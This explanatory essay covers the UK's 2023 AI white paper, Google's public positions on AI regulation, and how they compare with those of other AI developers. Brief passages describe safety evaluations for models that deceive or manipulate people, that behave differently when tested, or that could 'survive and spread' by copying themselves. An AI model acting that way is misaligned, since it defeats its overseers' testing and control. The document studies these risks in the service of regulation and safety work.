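# Google's Response to the UK's 2023 White Paper on AI Regulation

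## What the UK proposed in March 2023 and what it asked

In March 2023 the UK government proposed to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through five general principles, which existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, would apply in their own fields. It invited comments until 21 June 2023. Google's response, both to the government and in public, mattered because the company was one of the few building the large general-purpose models that fitted the plan least well, and because the government had not yet decided how much legal responsibility such companies should carry.

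The UK government set out its proposal in a white paper, a policy document that often precedes legislation. Michelle Donelan, Secretary of State at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), presented *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* to Parliament on 29 March 2023. It built on a July 2022 policy paper that had drawn more than 130 responses. Most respondents liked the idea of leaving AI to existing regulators but worried about coordination. Some described expensive, time-consuming confusion when no regulator was clearly responsible for a problem. The 2023 plan kept the existing regulators in charge and added central support.

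### How the framework would work

The government wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. It described AI by two characteristics that make it difficult to regulate, without giving a legal definition. The first, adaptivity, makes outcomes hard to explain because a trained system works from patterns in data that people often cannot easily discern, and it may develop abilities its programmers did not envisage. The second, autonomy, makes it hard to say who is responsible for an outcome because some systems make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control.

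The government also would not assign risk levels to whole sectors. Some AI in critical infrastructure only looks for superficial scratches on machinery, and officials thought it disproportionate to class that as high risk because of where it is used. They likewise thought a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop should be regulated more lightly than a similar one used in medical diagnosis.

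Within each field, regulators would apply five principles, which the government based on those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

- Safety, security and robustness. AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and the organisations behind them should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability. Organisations should tell the relevant people how, when and why they use an AI system, and those people should be able to understand how it reaches its decisions, to a degree that fits the risk.
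- Fairness. Systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly against individuals or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance. Organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI effectively, with clear lines of responsibility.
- Contestability and redress. Where appropriate, people should be able to contest an AI decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

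Under the fifth principle, the government created no new rights or routes to compensation, and expected regulators only to clarify existing routes.

The white paper uses a fictional recruitment firm to show how its approach would work. The firm uses AI to shortlist job applicants, and the system may discriminate against groups that employers have rarely hired. The equality and data protection regulators would issue joint guidance with the body that inspects employment agencies. The guidance could cover what information to give applicants, how to check suppliers, how to look for bias and how to let people challenge a result. The firm could then use published technical standards to follow the guidance. It would not deal with a dedicated AI regulator, because the government did not want one. Ministers argued that a new cross-sector body would cause confusion and probably conflict with the work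 of existing expert regulators.

The UK government proposed no new statute at first, reasoning that rigid legal requirements could hold back innovation and slow its own response to later technical change. Some respondents in 2022 had objected that principles without legal force would be unenforceable, and some regulators feared that they lacked the statutory basis to consider the principles. In response, the government outlined a possible second stage. After a trial period, and when Parliament had time, it expected to introduce a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles.

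That duty would have been fairly light. A regulator would have to show that it had taken the principles into account, but it could still conclude that a given principle required no action in its sector. The government also reserved the right to drop the duty if monitoring suggested that the voluntary approach was working. Because the duty would bind only regulators, it would affect a company such as Google only through how regulators then used their existing powers.

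The white paper's name for the added layer of support was "central functions". Government staff would:

- monitor and evaluate the whole framework;
- help regulators to interpret the principles consistently;
- assess risks that cut across sectors;
- support innovators, including through a sandbox, a scheme in which regulators help companies to bring new products to market;
- educate businesses and the public;
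- scan for new developments;
- keep the UK's approach compatible with those of other countries.

The risk work was the most ambitious item. It included a register of AI risks across the economy and covered unlikely but very severe dangers, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence. If a serious risk fell outside every regulator's remit, the central team would propose a remedy, for example changing a remit.

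DSIT planned to run these functions from inside government at first and to consider later whether an independent body would do it better. It also suggested a pooled team of AI experts to help regulators that lacked technical staff. Regulators would receive the principles within six months, but supporting work such as the draft risk register and the first evaluation report would come a year or more after publication.

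### Foundation models and legal responsibility

Sector-led regulation works best for products that belong to a sector, which foundation models do not. Developers train these models on vast quantities of data, and others can adapt them to many tasks. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the best-known kind. The UK government acknowledged that foundation models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. It also recognised that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it.

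Ministers thought it was too early to regulate foundation models specifically, because doing so might stifle innovation and discourage adoption. They preferred to monitor the models closely through the central functions and rely on technical standards and assurance (audits, impact assessments and performance tests). Individual regulators could still issue guidance or requirements for language models within their own fields.

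The white paper's one concrete idea aimed at the models themselves was to monitor compute, the processing power a developer uses in training. Officials considered compute much easier to assess and govern than data or talent, and they suggested that monitoring it could involve a legal duty to report models over a certain size. They also cautioned that if development became increasingly open-source, with models freely available for others to use and adapt, compute might become a less reliable guide to who had access to powerful models.

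The government said that legal responsibility for an AI risk should rest with whoever in the supply chain can best identify, assess and mitigate it, but it declined to apply this rule. For a language model, the best-placed party might be the developer, who knows how it was built, or the deployer, who knows what it is for. The government warned that putting liability on a business that merely uses AI could deter adoption, while putting too much on foundation-model developers because third parties might use their models in many ways "would hamper innovation". DSIT therefore proposed no change to the law and promised further study.

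This was probably the most important gap in the plan for Google. Some respondents in 2022 had already urged the government to target foundation models where appropriate, to relieve smaller companies of liability. The second warning favoured the developers instead, but did not resolve the issue.

The consultation had 33 questions. Most were about the principles, the duty, the central functions and the sandbox. Seven were about legal responsibility (marked L) and foundation models (marked F). The length limits below come from the copy of the form in *UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation* (2023), the response from the Publishers Association, a trade body.

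| Question | What the government asked | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | What challenges might arise when regulators apply the principles across different AI systems, and how the framework could address them | Up to three sentences |
| L2.1 | Whether existing legal frameworks would allocate responsibility fairly and effectively across the AI life cycle | Agree–disagree scale |
| L2.2 | How to improve that allocation | One or two sentences |
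| L3 | How businesses that develop, use or sell AI manage risk, including in their supply chains, and how government could help | Up to three sentences |
| F1 | What challenges foundation models, including open-source ones, pose for regulators trying to determine legal responsibility | Two or three sentences |
| F2 | Whether measuring compute is a potential tool for governing foundation models | Agree–disagree scale |
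| F3 | Whether other approaches to governing them would be more effective | One or two sentences |

To agree with F2, a respondent had only to accept that measuring compute was "a potential tool that could be considered". A company could accept that without endorsing a reporting duty or a threshold, so its agreement on F2 alone would reveal little about what it would accept in law.

The government also printed some questions in two versions. In the body of the white paper, question 1 was whether making organisations disclose their use of AI would "improve" transparency. In the annex, it was whether disclosure would "adequately ensure" transparency, a much stronger claim. The Publishers Association responded to the stronger wording, while *AI White Paper, consultation response*, a submission by Blakely, Diker Vanberg and colleagues for an association of technology-law academics, used the weaker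 one. DSIT dated its correction 4 July, after the consultation had closed. The three foundation-model questions were the same in both places.

### How the government would publish the answers

The Publishers Association noted at the top of its copy that respondents and answers would all be published, "but not linked together". The government's privacy text, which survives in the form that Blakely and colleagues completed, confirms that they would not be linked. Officials said they would list respondents, naming organisations where possible, and anonymise the feedback, but they promised only a summary of views, not the full answers. Under the separate privacy notice, the UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), officials would generally share insights in aggregate and would redact personal identifiers where possible.

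The UK government replied to the consultation in February 2024 with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). DSIT had received 409 written responses, 232 through the online survey and 177 by email. Excluding duplicates and blanks, there were 359. The reply summarises opinion in graded phrases, where "some" respondents means between a tenth and a fifth of them and "a small number" means fewer than ten. Readers cannot tell from these phrases which companies held a particular view.

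The list of respondents is also incomplete. DSIT named only the 207 respondents who had used the online survey and accepted its privacy terms. The list includes Microsoft, Stability AI and Hugging Face, but not Google, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Their absence is only weak evidence that they didn't respond, because the government left out all 150 email submissions that it counted. A large company had some reason to prefer email, since the online form limited answers to two or three sentences. Of the emailed responses, 88 went beyond the consultation questions or didn't explicitly refer to them.

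DSIT also held 19 roundtables and 28 bilateral meetings, where companies could speak to officials directly. Its summary of the roundtables did not attribute views to named companies. Respondents could publish their own responses, as the Publishers Association did. Unless a developer did so, readers cannot tell from the official record what it answered.

### What changed while the consultation was open

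On 20 April 2023, three weeks into the consultation, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, the Brain team, which was part of Google Research. DeepMind, a UK-based laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, had until then been a separate unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, became head of the combined unit. He promised close collaboration with Google's product teams in a note to staff that Google DeepMind (2023) published.

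The white paper presented DeepMind as a British success, citing its work on predicting the structure of proteins. By the time responses were due, DeepMind was part of Google's central AI effort. Statements from Google DeepMind after 20 April therefore come from inside Google, although its researchers and Google's policy staff continued to publish under their own names on different subjects.

Four days after the merger, the government put an initial £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, which ministers had first announced in March. The money would go into infrastructure and public-service procurement, according to the UK government's press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, which gave Google's chatbot Bard as an example of the technology. The taskforce would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and its job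 was to build national capability in foundation models and work on their safety and reliability. While setting up this specialist body, the government was still asking whether the models needed special rules.

On 24 May the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), covered risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The white paper, published eight weeks earlier, had given existential risk as an example in a box about the central risk team. The executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce, and to work with the government so that its approach kept pace with the technology. The participants also discussed safety measures that laboratories might adopt voluntarily. The statement contains no commitment to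 binding rules, and because it is joint, it does not show which participant raised which risk.

Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, in Darlington. The UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) records that they discussed growth in the technology industry and the UK's ambitions in science. Google's leadership met the Prime Minister twice in the last month of the consultation. The questions had not changed since March, and the consultation closed at 11:45pm on 21 June.

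## What Google said about regulators and advanced models in mid-2023

Searches did not find Google's submission to the consultation, so this account relies on what Google said elsewhere in May and June 2023, mainly in a policy paper for governments in general and in comments to a US agency. Some of these statements mention the UK plan, but none responds to the UK's 33 questions, so they show what Google wanted from regulators, not what it told DSIT. A later document that is easy to mistake for the submission, Google DeepMind's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), answers a separate request from the Technology Secretary in September 2023 about seven areas of safety for frontier models (general-purpose models at or beyond the capability of the most advanced existing ones).

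### Public support for the UK plan

Google publicly welcomed the white paper while the consultation was open. On 19 May its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, published a blog post to launch Google's policy paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In the post, *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, Walker (2023) said Google was encouraged to see governments addressing AI policy seriously, and gave three examples: the UK's approach, Singapore's AI Verify testing framework and a US framework for managing AI risk. None of the three imposed new binding rules on AI companies. The policy paper's longer list of government initiatives includes the European Union's draft AI Act, which Walker left out without explaining why.

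A week later Sundar Pichai discussed the white paper with the Prime Minister at a meeting in Darlington. The UK government said they talked about getting the "right regulatory guardrails" in place while driving innovation, but did not report Pichai's opinion of the plan.

Debbie Weinstein, Google's UK managing director, gave the warmest endorsement, calling the UK's approach "best in class". Information Age's *Google UK chief shares approval of AI regulation approach* is an undated, second-hand account of her interview, but the events it mentions date it to June 2023. Weinstein liked the distinction between AI features in an app such as Gmail and AI for a specific industry such as healthcare or finance. She also liked having general principles as guardrails while each expert body governs the applications in its own field. The article includes no comment from her on foundation models or legal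 responsibility, the two questions the government had left open.

In February 2024 the UK government named Google DeepMind among the companies that had supported its approach, which fits what Walker and Weinstein said. Google supported sector-led regulation in general but had firm views on how it should work.

### A hub that advises and regulators that decide

On 12 June, nine days before the UK deadline, Google gave its most detailed account of how to organise regulators. It was responding to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that had asked how to make AI systems accountable. The agency received more than 1,450 comments, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*.

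In its NTIA comments, Google recommended a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which a central body with AI expertise would advise each sector's regulators, who would keep the power to make and enforce rules. For the hub, Google suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. Google contrasted this model with a "Department of AI". Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) contrasted Google's words with OpenAI's call for a new agency to license powerful models.

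Google objected that a new agency would write its rules "upstream", before anyone had put the technology to a particular use, and that such rules would not adapt to settings as different as banking and healthcare. According to OnMSFT's *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI* (2023), Walker similarly told the Washington Post that AI would affect so many sectors that each needed regulators who understood its particular problems. Google's *Recommendations for Regulating AI*, an undated paper that draws together the company's advice to governments, compares AI to mathematics and biology, which no government regulates as whole fields. It also argues that many "AI issues" are common to any complex software that a bank or a shop already uses.

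In its May policy paper, Google wanted governments to require each regulator to explain how its existing powers apply to AI and how companies can show that they comply, using international standards where possible. Regulators would also report regularly on the skills they lacked. If a hospital wanted to use AI to read scans, for example, the medical regulator would decide how accurate the system had to be, and the hub could advise on how to test it.

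Most of this matches the white paper. Both plans would add central expertise and keep existing regulators in charge instead of creating a new one. The UK's proposed pool of AI experts would have done much of what Google wanted its hub to do. But the UK's central team had a wider job because it would also look for risks that no regulator covered, while Google described its hub mainly as a source of technical guidance and coordination.

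In its policy paper, Google called for legal requirements on companies, whereas the white paper proposed none. Google said governments should require high-risk AI systems to have documentation of their intended uses and known risks, and to undergo expert risk assessments with the results disclosed. Deployments that did not comply would face penalties. But the experts could be the company's own staff if they were independent, trade secrets would be protected, and companies would get a reasonable chance to fix problems. Google addressed these proposals to governments in general and did not say that the UK should add them to its plan.

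### Judging AI against the alternative

Google also asked for "parity", meaning that sector regulators should hold an AI system to the same standard as the person or process it would replace, unless they can justify a difference. None of the white paper's five principles sets that benchmark.

In its recommendations, Google reasoned that people forgive human mistakes more readily than a machine's and often don't notice the flaws in existing decisions. A regulator that demanded near-perfection from AI could therefore block a system that was better than current practice. Google also compared AI with humans on explanations, saying that human decision-makers often don't have to explain themselves, and that when they do, nobody can be sure they have given their real reasons.

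Google thought the benchmark could be lower or higher depending on whether enough people could do the work. A less accurate system might be acceptable for helping to triage patients in a crisis if there were too few qualified people. For tasks that plenty of people can do, such as driving, AI might have to be much better than they are. A system that was more accurate overall might still be unacceptable if it performed significantly worse than existing methods for some groups.

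Google wanted regulators to weigh the likelihood of harm as well as its severity, and to count the benefits that would be lost if AI wasn't used. Under its scheme, an application could still be high-risk if the harm it might cause was "very unlikely" but "catastrophic".

Parity is a sensible test when a system takes over a task that people already do, such as reading scans, but it is harder to apply to a foundation model, which has no single task and so no obvious human equivalent. Different people also make different errors, whereas a defect in a widely used model can recur in every product built on it, as the white paper recognised. A regulator that compared each product with a human worker could find them all acceptable and still miss the effect of them all failing in the same way at once.

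### Making the deployer responsible

The white paper had left open whether the developer or the deployer of a language model should be responsible for its risks. Google said the deployer should be responsible, meaning the organisation that puts the model to a particular use.

Google argued that only the deployer knows the context. A company that sells a multipurpose AI component can explain in general terms how it built the component and what limits apply in foreseeable uses, but it can't check what its customers do with it. Google compared such a supplier to a brickmaker, who can't predict every building that someone might make. Suppliers' only disclosure obligation would be to make sure that their terms of sale did not prevent customers from meeting their own disclosure rules.

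The company repeated this view to NTIA in June, writing that deployers had "unparalleled awareness" of their specific uses. Its May paper was less clear about who would write the documents for a high-risk system. It said they had to include advice for "independent deployers", which implies that somebody further up the supply chain would write them. In June, Google explicitly asked deployers to provide the documentation.

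This arrangement would suit a company that sells models to other businesses. But Google also deploys its own models in products such as Search and Bard, and it would have the deployer's duties for those products.

The argument is weak because someone can know the context in which a model is used without knowing the model itself. A recruitment firm can test whether its system rejects too many applicants from one group, but it may not be able to find the cause in the training data or fix it. Google's other recommendations would have made this harder. It advised caution about requiring companies to disclose training data, partly because of copyright and privacy. Google itself pointed out that businesses building on open-source models can't reliably know where the data came from unless the publisher reveals it.

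Google's testing also fits poorly with the comparison to a brickmaker. Jen Gennai, who led its responsible innovation team, described that testing to MPs in February 2023, a month before the white paper (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Her team tried to break products before release, for example by looking for unfair bias. After release, users in effect continued the tests, and their examples helped Google decide what to investigate and how to train a model to avoid certain uses. Gennai was not discussing legal responsibility, but a supplier that learns from its customers' problems and can retrain the product has far more knowledge and control than a brickmaker.

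Google thought governments could require organisations that develop or use AI to have independent auditors check their internal processes periodically. The auditors would check whether the organisation had set suitable goals, put people in charge of meeting them and prepared to deal with failures. Such an audit can expose carelessness, but it could miss a serious fault in a careful developer's model if nobody had thought to test for it.

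### What Google wanted for the most capable models

Google said much less about the most advanced models than about uses of AI. It mainly asked for help with cooperation. In the May paper, Google proposed a Global Forum on AI, based on an existing forum where technology companies work together against terrorist content. Members would agree on common practices for red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), rewarding people who report faults and marking AI-generated content. Google also wanted governments to fund safety research together with the leading laboratories.

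Google asked for "competition safe harbors" to give legal protection to AI developers that cooperate on safety. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so two developers that agreed to delay their models until both had passed a safety test might worry that a regulator would treat the delay as collusion. A safe harbour would specify which safety work they could do together without that risk.

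Google told NTIA that the government should require high cybersecurity standards, including controls on who can access AI systems. It also wanted trade controls on particular AI software and on organisations that might threaten global security. It opposed disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets or confidential information, partly because adversaries might benefit.

Most of these measures would have helped developers work on safety or protect what they had built. Apart from the security standards, only one proposal pointed towards new limits on the models themselves. Google suggested that governments consider "thresholds (e.g., size, capability)" above which an AI system might present new risks and need additional oversight. This resembled the white paper's idea of monitoring compute and was about as tentative. Google did not propose a figure, describe the oversight or name a body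 to carry it out. Its recommendations to NTIA a few weeks later included no equivalent.

OnMSFT reported that Walker considered the licensing of large models worth exploring, although he wanted the US government to take a broader approach across all sectors and agencies. Google's written recommendations did not include licensing, a duty to report large training runs, a requirement for outsiders to test frontier models before release, or a power for regulators to stop a release.

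The rules for high-risk systems might not have filled this gap. Google defined a system as high-risk based on its intended application, for example if that application could significantly harm people or cut them off from essential services. A hospital's diagnostic tool would clearly qualify, but even a very capable general-purpose model might not, because its developer could offer it without a specific application in mind.

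### Testing a model before anyone uses it

Researchers at Google DeepMind were working on this problem at the same time. In late May 2023, Shevlane, Farquhar, Garfinkel and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which explains how developers could look for severe dangers in a model while still training it. The paper defines extreme risks as those that could cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society and politics.

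"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous capability evaluations test what a model can do, such as carry out cyberattacks, deceive and manipulate people, or help someone obtain a weapon. Alignment evaluations test what the model is inclined to do, including whether it would use such abilities to cause harm without being asked.

Developers need to evaluate both a model's abilities and its tendencies. A well-behaved model with a dangerous ability may still be a threat if a malicious person can get it to help, and a model with harmful tendencies may cause damage without any malicious user. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Before deploying such a model, a developer would need strong protection against misuse and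 strong evidence that the model behaves as intended. The researchers also warned that evaluations can miss dangers, for example because a model may behave differently under test or gain new abilities when users connect it to other tools.

None of this depends on knowing which sector will use the model. The tests have to happen before there is a deployer, so the developer is the obvious party to run them or give outside testers access. The research therefore supports making developers responsible for at least some risk assessment. It also offers a way to apply the capability threshold that Google's policy paper had only asked governments to consider.

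Shevlane and colleagues suggested that policymakers could require external audits of highly capable general-purpose models. Google's policy staff did not ask for such a requirement in the same months. The research paper had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit organisations as well as Google DeepMind. It shows that people inside Google thought model-level audits were worth proposing, but it doesn't commit Google to supporting a law that would require them.

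### Who deals with a fault in the model itself?

The main objection to sector-led regulation was that it could leave no regulator responsible for the models themselves. For example, a bank might answer customers with a language model that sometimes invents plausible figures, while a hospital uses the same model to summarise patients' notes and a recruiter uses it to compare applicants. Each organisation's regulator can tell it to check the results or stop using the model. But none of the regulators may have the power to make the developer fix the model, and each may see too few failures to realise that they have a common cause.

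Carnegie UK (2023), a foundation whose work on online harm shaped the UK's Online Safety Bill, objected in its consultation response to a siloed, wait-and-see approach. The bill instead created a legal duty of care that covers a company's own systems and processes and is enforced by a regulator. A similar duty for AI could apply to a developer before its model caused problems in any particular sector. In September, Carnegie UK told a House of Lords committee that regulation could protect people while evidence of harm was still accumulating, and also let innovation flourish.

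The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, argued in *Regulating AI in the UK* (July 2023) that large parts of the economy were unregulated or only partly regulated, so it was unclear who would apply the principles there. One example was recruitment, which the white paper had used to show how well regulators could work together. This gap is a problem even if regulation should focus on uses, as Google argued, because some uses have no sector regulator for a hub to advise.

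Law scholars at the University of Bristol said the white paper might seem obsolete before its consultation closed, given the speed of developments. In *Response to the UK's March 2023 White Paper* (2023), they disputed the claim that the white paper made good use of existing regulators' skills. They also doubted that five general principles would be a clearer, more unified framework than the existing patchwork of laws.

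Google argued, as it did to NTIA, that regulators who know their sector work better than a new agency with general rules. This is convincing where how serious an error is depends on how the model is used. An invented figure may be a nuisance in a draft advertisement but fatal in a prescription, so a single error limit for all language models would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. A medical regulator is better placed to set the limit for prescriptions than an agency that deals only with AI.

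The answer is weaker when the fault has to be fixed in the model itself. Google's hub could help regulators recognise that they were seeing the same defect, but it could only advise them. The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* made a similar criticism of relying on NIST, which lacks enforcement authority. Some of the dangers that Shevlane and colleagues wanted to test for, such as a model helping someone acquire weapons, might also appear before any bank or hospital had bought the model.

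Google later repeated its proposal in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*. In response, the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, used Google's argument about expertise against the proposal. Its *Statement on Google's AI Principles* pointed out that the same model could act as a therapist, an investment adviser and a pharmacist. If 20 agencies each had to evaluate it, the developer would face 20 sets of rules and none of the agencies would understand the technology well. Google could reply that the hub would supply the technical knowledge, but then the body that understood the model would have no power over it, and the agencies with power would be responsible only for its uses.

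A government could leave uses of AI to sector regulators and give one body authority over only the few most capable models. Google's case against a "Department of AI" is much weaker against that arrangement, because the medical regulator, for example, would still decide what was safe in medicine. In mid-2023 Google had not proposed such a body, but it had not ruled one out either. Its policy paper raised the idea of thresholds, and Walker was willing to explore licensing.

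## How other AI developers' positions compared

Some of Google's competitors asked for much stricter rules on the most capable models than Google did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta do not appear to have published responses to the white paper, so this comparison is based mainly on what they said between May and July 2023, especially to NTIA, the US agency that Google also addressed. It also uses UK evidence from later that year. By then the debate had changed, and the government had hosted a summit on AI safety and founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to evaluate advanced models.

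### OpenAI: licences for future models

OpenAI wrote to NTIA on the same day as Google. Its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable foundation models. Developers would notify the government of training runs they expected to produce such models, and would need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Licence holders might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security. OpenAI pointed out that governments already license air travel, drug manufacturing and banking.

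OpenAI also suggested licensing requirements for computing providers as a way to enforce the rules. It did not explain how this would work, but a developer that needs a licence to get enough computing power cannot easily train a frontier model illegally.

OpenAI acknowledged "many open questions" about the proposal's design, and the test for who needs a licence depends on knowing which earlier models were safe. OpenAI was hesitant about outside assessment, which it said "may be increasingly valuable" as models improve. Nobody had settled how to choose the assessors or what standard they should apply. OpenAI already gave outside testers early access to its systems, but it chose those testers itself.

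Licensing would have supplemented sector regulation. OpenAI expected some rules to apply across all fields and others to a single field, and it called the work of regulators in areas such as medicine and employment a critical part of the system. It therefore agreed with Google about most uses of AI. The two companies differed over whether the most capable models needed additional controls, and who should run them. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for a new independent agency to oversee licensing, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft urges lawmakers to adopt new guidelines for responsible AI*.

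OpenAI did not repeat the request when a House of Lords committee asked whether the UK needed more regulation. In written evidence dated 5 December 2023, OpenAI (2024) backed AISI, better tests of dangerous capabilities and red-teaming by independent experts. It said better tests would help policymakers decide which systems needed "heightened safety obligations", but it did not mention licensing. The evidence does not explain the omission, which may reflect a change of mind or just a different audience.

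### Anthropic: registration and compulsory testing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed more specific duties than OpenAI but no licence. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), also written for NTIA, called for developers to register very large training runs confidentially with their own government before starting them. An entry might include the model's size, the computing power, a safety plan, the procedures for halting the run and the people responsible. Anthropic suggested a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs in training.

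The white paper had suggested a similar reporting duty without specifying a threshold for computing power. Anthropic did not consider computing power a good measure of danger. It expected any such threshold to become outdated quickly and wanted regulation to depend on what a model can do, with computing power as a stopgap until better tests existed.

Those tests would support a risk threshold. Once research had established one, the government would require developers to evaluate every model against it. A model below the threshold could go ahead after a check that it met existing safety standards. If a model was above the threshold and its safeguards were insufficient, the developer would have to notify regulators and halt deployment until appropriate safeguards were in place, which would have much the same effect as refusing a licence.

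Anthropic also wanted to make outside red-teaming a legal condition for releasing advanced models. Under its proposal, NIST, the US standards body that Google had suggested as its hub, could organise the testing, or researchers could do it through remote access. Anthropic said good outside testers had to be available before the rule took effect, because nearly everyone with the necessary skills worked for a private AI laboratory.

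Since November 2022, Anthropic had worked with the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test whether its model could "survive and spread" by copying itself and acquiring resources. Anthropic concluded that auditors need more access than ordinary customers. A model that fails at a task may succeed after a little extra training, so an auditor who cannot do that training may miss a dangerous ability. Giving auditors the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would let them do this but increase the risk of theft. Anthropic was building a tool that would let auditors train the model without seeing the weights.

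Anthropic agreed with Google that a developer can't foresee every use of its model, but concluded that developers, deployers and users should share liability, depending on factors such as how far a customer had modified the model. It also suggested that carefully designed liability rules could penalise companies that failed to evaluate their systems adequately and disclose the risks. Like Google, it wanted protection for trade secrets and clearer competition law.

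### Microsoft and Meta on licensing

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) came out on 25 May, six days after Google's policy paper. Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023) reported that Microsoft wanted a new agency, and licences for both highly capable models and the data centres that train and run them. Its president, Brad Smith, compared powerful models to aeroplanes and buses at a conference held by the trade body techUK. City AM's *Microsoft rallies behind licensing regime for AI firms to ensure safety* reported him saying that such a model would probably have to pass a safety review before deployment and should probably get a licence.

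Microsoft later applied the plan to Britain in a UK edition, also called *Governing AI*, which is undated but refers to events of late 2023. Microsoft welcomed the white paper's approach of having sector regulators apply existing laws to AI applications, but wanted additional rules for the most capable models and the data centres behind them. It also proposed a law requiring "safety brakes" on high-risk AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid. The law would cover only systems that control infrastructure, so it was compatible with the white paper's decision not to treat all AI in critical infrastructure as high risk.

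Owen Larter, a Microsoft policy director, explained the proposed licence for AI models to a Lords committee on 14 November. Under it, a developer would have to show that it had tested its model thoroughly and addressed the risks it found, protect the model from theft, and share information with governments (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Microsoft supported both model licensing and sector-led regulation.

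No comparable statement from Meta in mid-2023 was found, but Rob Sherman, one of its policy executives, spoke at the same hearing. He broadly agreed with Larter about regulating according to risk but questioned licensing. He argued that only large companies could handle the extra work of getting advance approval, so licensing would limit competition. He preferred agreed standards that companies would have to meet. Each company would assess its own model and document the result before release, and a regulator could check the work afterwards. Sherman accepted a committee member's comparison to company accounts, which firms must prepare in a standard way but the government doesn't approve one by one.

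Both witnesses wanted to divide responsibility between developers and deployers. Sherman thought the developer should be responsible for the training data and for explaining what the model can do, while a company that builds a product from the model should make sure the product suits its purpose. He said users should also be responsible if they misuse it. Larter likewise expected developers to explain a model's limits and deployers to be responsible for how they use it.

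### The five companies side by side

The table uses statements from mid-2023 unless it gives another date, but some of Microsoft's details come from its later UK evidence. "No statement found" does not mean a company opposed the idea.

| Company | New regulator or existing ones | Licensing or registration | Outside testing | Who carries the duty | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Existing ones, with an advisory hub | Neither in its written proposals; Kent Walker willing to explore licensing | Possible audits of company processes; no statement found backing compulsory outside tests of frontier models | Mainly the deployer | Documents and risk assessments for high-risk uses, with trade secrets protected |
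| OpenAI | Existing ones, plus a new agency for licensing | Both, for future highly capable models | Increasingly valuable, but method unsettled | The developer for highly capable models, alongside sector rules for uses | Possible reports to government on large training runs |
| Anthropic | NIST for testing standards; no statement found on a new regulator | Confidential registration; no licence in its NTIA comment | Compulsory before the release of advanced models | Shared | Test methods and results, in confidence where necessary |
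| Microsoft | Existing ones for applications; a new agency for powerful models | Licences for powerful models and data centres | Safety review before deployment | Shared | Information about models for governments |
| Meta (November 2023) | Existing ones for many risks; no statement found on a new one | Against licensing | Company's own assessment, which a regulator could check | Shared, including users | Documented assessments |

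Wei, Moulange and two other policy researchers made a similar comparison of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (together with Google) in their 2023 paper *Lab Statements on AI Governance*. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic supported licensing or registration, and left Google's cell in the table blank. Their search took only nine hours of work, and they warned that a longer one might fill some of the blanks.

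Wei and colleagues' totals sometimes make the companies' positions look more similar than they were. The researchers counted all three companies as supporting independent review before training, but the entry for Google describes internal reviews and the one for Anthropic describes registration. At least one of the entries for Google relies on "Model evaluation for extreme risks", which was research and not company policy.

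The tabulation is more useful as a guide to what the companies already did. It records that all three red-teamed their models before release. In July 2023 they joined Microsoft, Meta and others in making voluntary safety and security commitments to the White House. The companies disagreed much more about whether the law should require testing than about whether to test.

### An illustration: dangerous advice from a triage tool

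Suppose a software firm builds a triage tool on another company's general-purpose model and sells it to a hospital. The tool tells a patient with signs of a heart attack to rest at home. Existing medical law would apply under every proposal, so the comparison depends on what each would have added.

Under the white paper, the model's developer would have had no new legal duty before release. The medical regulator would have used the five principles to guide the software firm and the hospital, for example on testing the tool and deciding who was accountable. After the dangerous advice, the regulator could have used its existing powers against the tool, and the patient would have relied on existing routes to redress. The government's central risk team could have looked for the same fault elsewhere but could not have ordered the developer to fix the model. A month after the consultation closed,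 the minister Paul Scully said the government was still considering how the framework would apply to the different parties, particularly for foundation models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*).

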